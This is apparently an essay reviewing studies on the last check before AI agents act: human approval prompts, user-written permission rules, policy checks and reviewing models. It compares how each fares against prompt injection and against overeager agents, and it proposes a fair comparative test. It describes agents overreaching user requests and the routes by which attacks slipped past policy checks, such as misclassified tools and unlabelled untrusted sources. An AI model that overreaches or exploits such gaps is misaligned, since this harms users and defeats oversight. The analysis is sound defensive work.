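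People who had more information clearly approved fewer unsafe requests. The added benefit of stating the effect is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the statement. Even with the best prompt, people approved about one unsafe request in four, so a person's approval doesn't guarantee that a request is safe.

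These volunteers made a dozen decisions in a study about approval. In ordinary use, if one request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and has little reason to keep reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

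Letting people set rules in advance might reduce the number of approval prompts. Ting Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

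The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but they blocked 20.1 points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than the model's review. People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They also approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

The model's review did better than these rules, which is some evidence for relying on judgement. However, the unwanted actions came from an overeager agent, not an attacker trying to deceive the reviewer. The result is also stronger evidence against leaving decisions open than against firm rules.

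### What outside checks miss

A policy check can't stop a harmful action that the policy allows. In Muruaga's tests, most of the direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one permitted action. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task. If the task is to add a meeting to a calendar, a rule that permits adding meetings also permits adding an attacker's. Such a rule can't prevent honest mistakes either, such as paying the right supplier twice the amount on the invoice. A reviewer with access to the invoice is much more likely to notice the error.

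A series of individually permitted actions can also cause harm. Banning certain combinations prevents some of this harm, but Muruaga's software starts a new record for each session, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in the next. Hossain and colleagues' software instead records which files came from which others, and it detected about 107 of 120 violations. When it could block actions, the share of unsafe effects carried out by one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If such software misses a connection, the person reading the prompt won't see it either.

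Suresh and Gao found that some of the successful attacks on GPT-4o aimed to make the agent give a misleading answer. A check on tool calls can't stop these attacks because they don't involve a tool call, but the user may still act on the answer.

The policy itself may be wrong. When Muruaga removed one banned pair, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. In another test, two data-export tools were classified as "write" tools instead of "send" tools, so the relevant ban didn't apply to them. The other attacks that got past AgentCap used values that the policy didn't protect or that came from a source nobody had labelled as untrusted.

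Policies can also be too strict. Suresh and Gao wrote a program that looks for conflicts between rules before anyone uses them. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another rule banned in combination with deletion. Users would probably complain about a rule that is too strict, but one that is too loose causes no complaints until somebody exploits it, so it could go unnoticed for much longer.

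### Choosing the last check

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Software refuses the dangerous ones, allows the harmless ones and sends the rest to a person. The evidence on rules and reviewers suggests adding another question, which is whether anyone can write down in advance what makes the action acceptable:

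| Action | Example | Last check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, with little at stake | Saving a draft reply | The agent's own judgement, with a log |
| Serious, but a rule can state when it's acceptable | Paying an invoice to the account on file, within a limit | A policy check |
| Serious, and dependent on facts that no rule can establish | Paying a supplier's new account | A policy check that blocks the action until a person has confirmed its exact effect |
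| Never needed for the task | Sending payroll records outside the company | A policy check that no approval can override |

Reading a file can be the first step in a leak, so software has to record each read, even though reads change nothing and are easy to classify as harmless.

A reviewing agent is useful for all serious actions if it can refuse them but can't permit what the policy forbids. An attacker who misleads it can then get through only actions that the policy already allows. Suppose the policy lets through 5% of harmful actions and the reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 0.5% get past both. Together they also block more legitimate actions than the policy does alone. If the policy allows 92% of legitimate actions and the reviewer approves 90% of those, about 83% go ahead.

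Software can refuse fewer actions by asking a person about some of them instead, but then people get more prompts and read them less carefully. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge these defences by how much agents can do without asking, as well as by how many tasks they complete. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action can be undone, so that people can save their attention for actions that can't be.

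### A fair contest between reviewers and rules

Existing tests tend to favour whichever check they were built to study, for example when the same people write both the tasks and the policy. A fairer test would give the same tasks and tools to four systems: one with a frontier model as reviewer, one with a policy check, one with both, and one with both plus a person who sees a statement of what the action would do. One team would write the policies from a description of the business, without seeing the tasks. A second team would attack each system thousands of times, with feedback on what failed. The tasks would include honest mistakes, genuine exceptions such as a supplier that has changed banks, and harm that builds up over several sessions.

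Researchers would count the harmful effects, the legitimate tasks completed and the number of times a person had to decide. The results would strongly support relying on a reviewer if the reviewer alone allowed no more harm than the policy check and completed more legitimate tasks. The case for rules would be strong if persistent attackers kept getting past the reviewer but not past a policy written by people who had never seen the attacks. If the combined system did clearly better than either, the remaining question would be how many legitimate tasks a company is willing to lose.

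The most serious actions would require a large test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed, a system has to withstand every one of about 3,000 independent attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack that the second team thought of.
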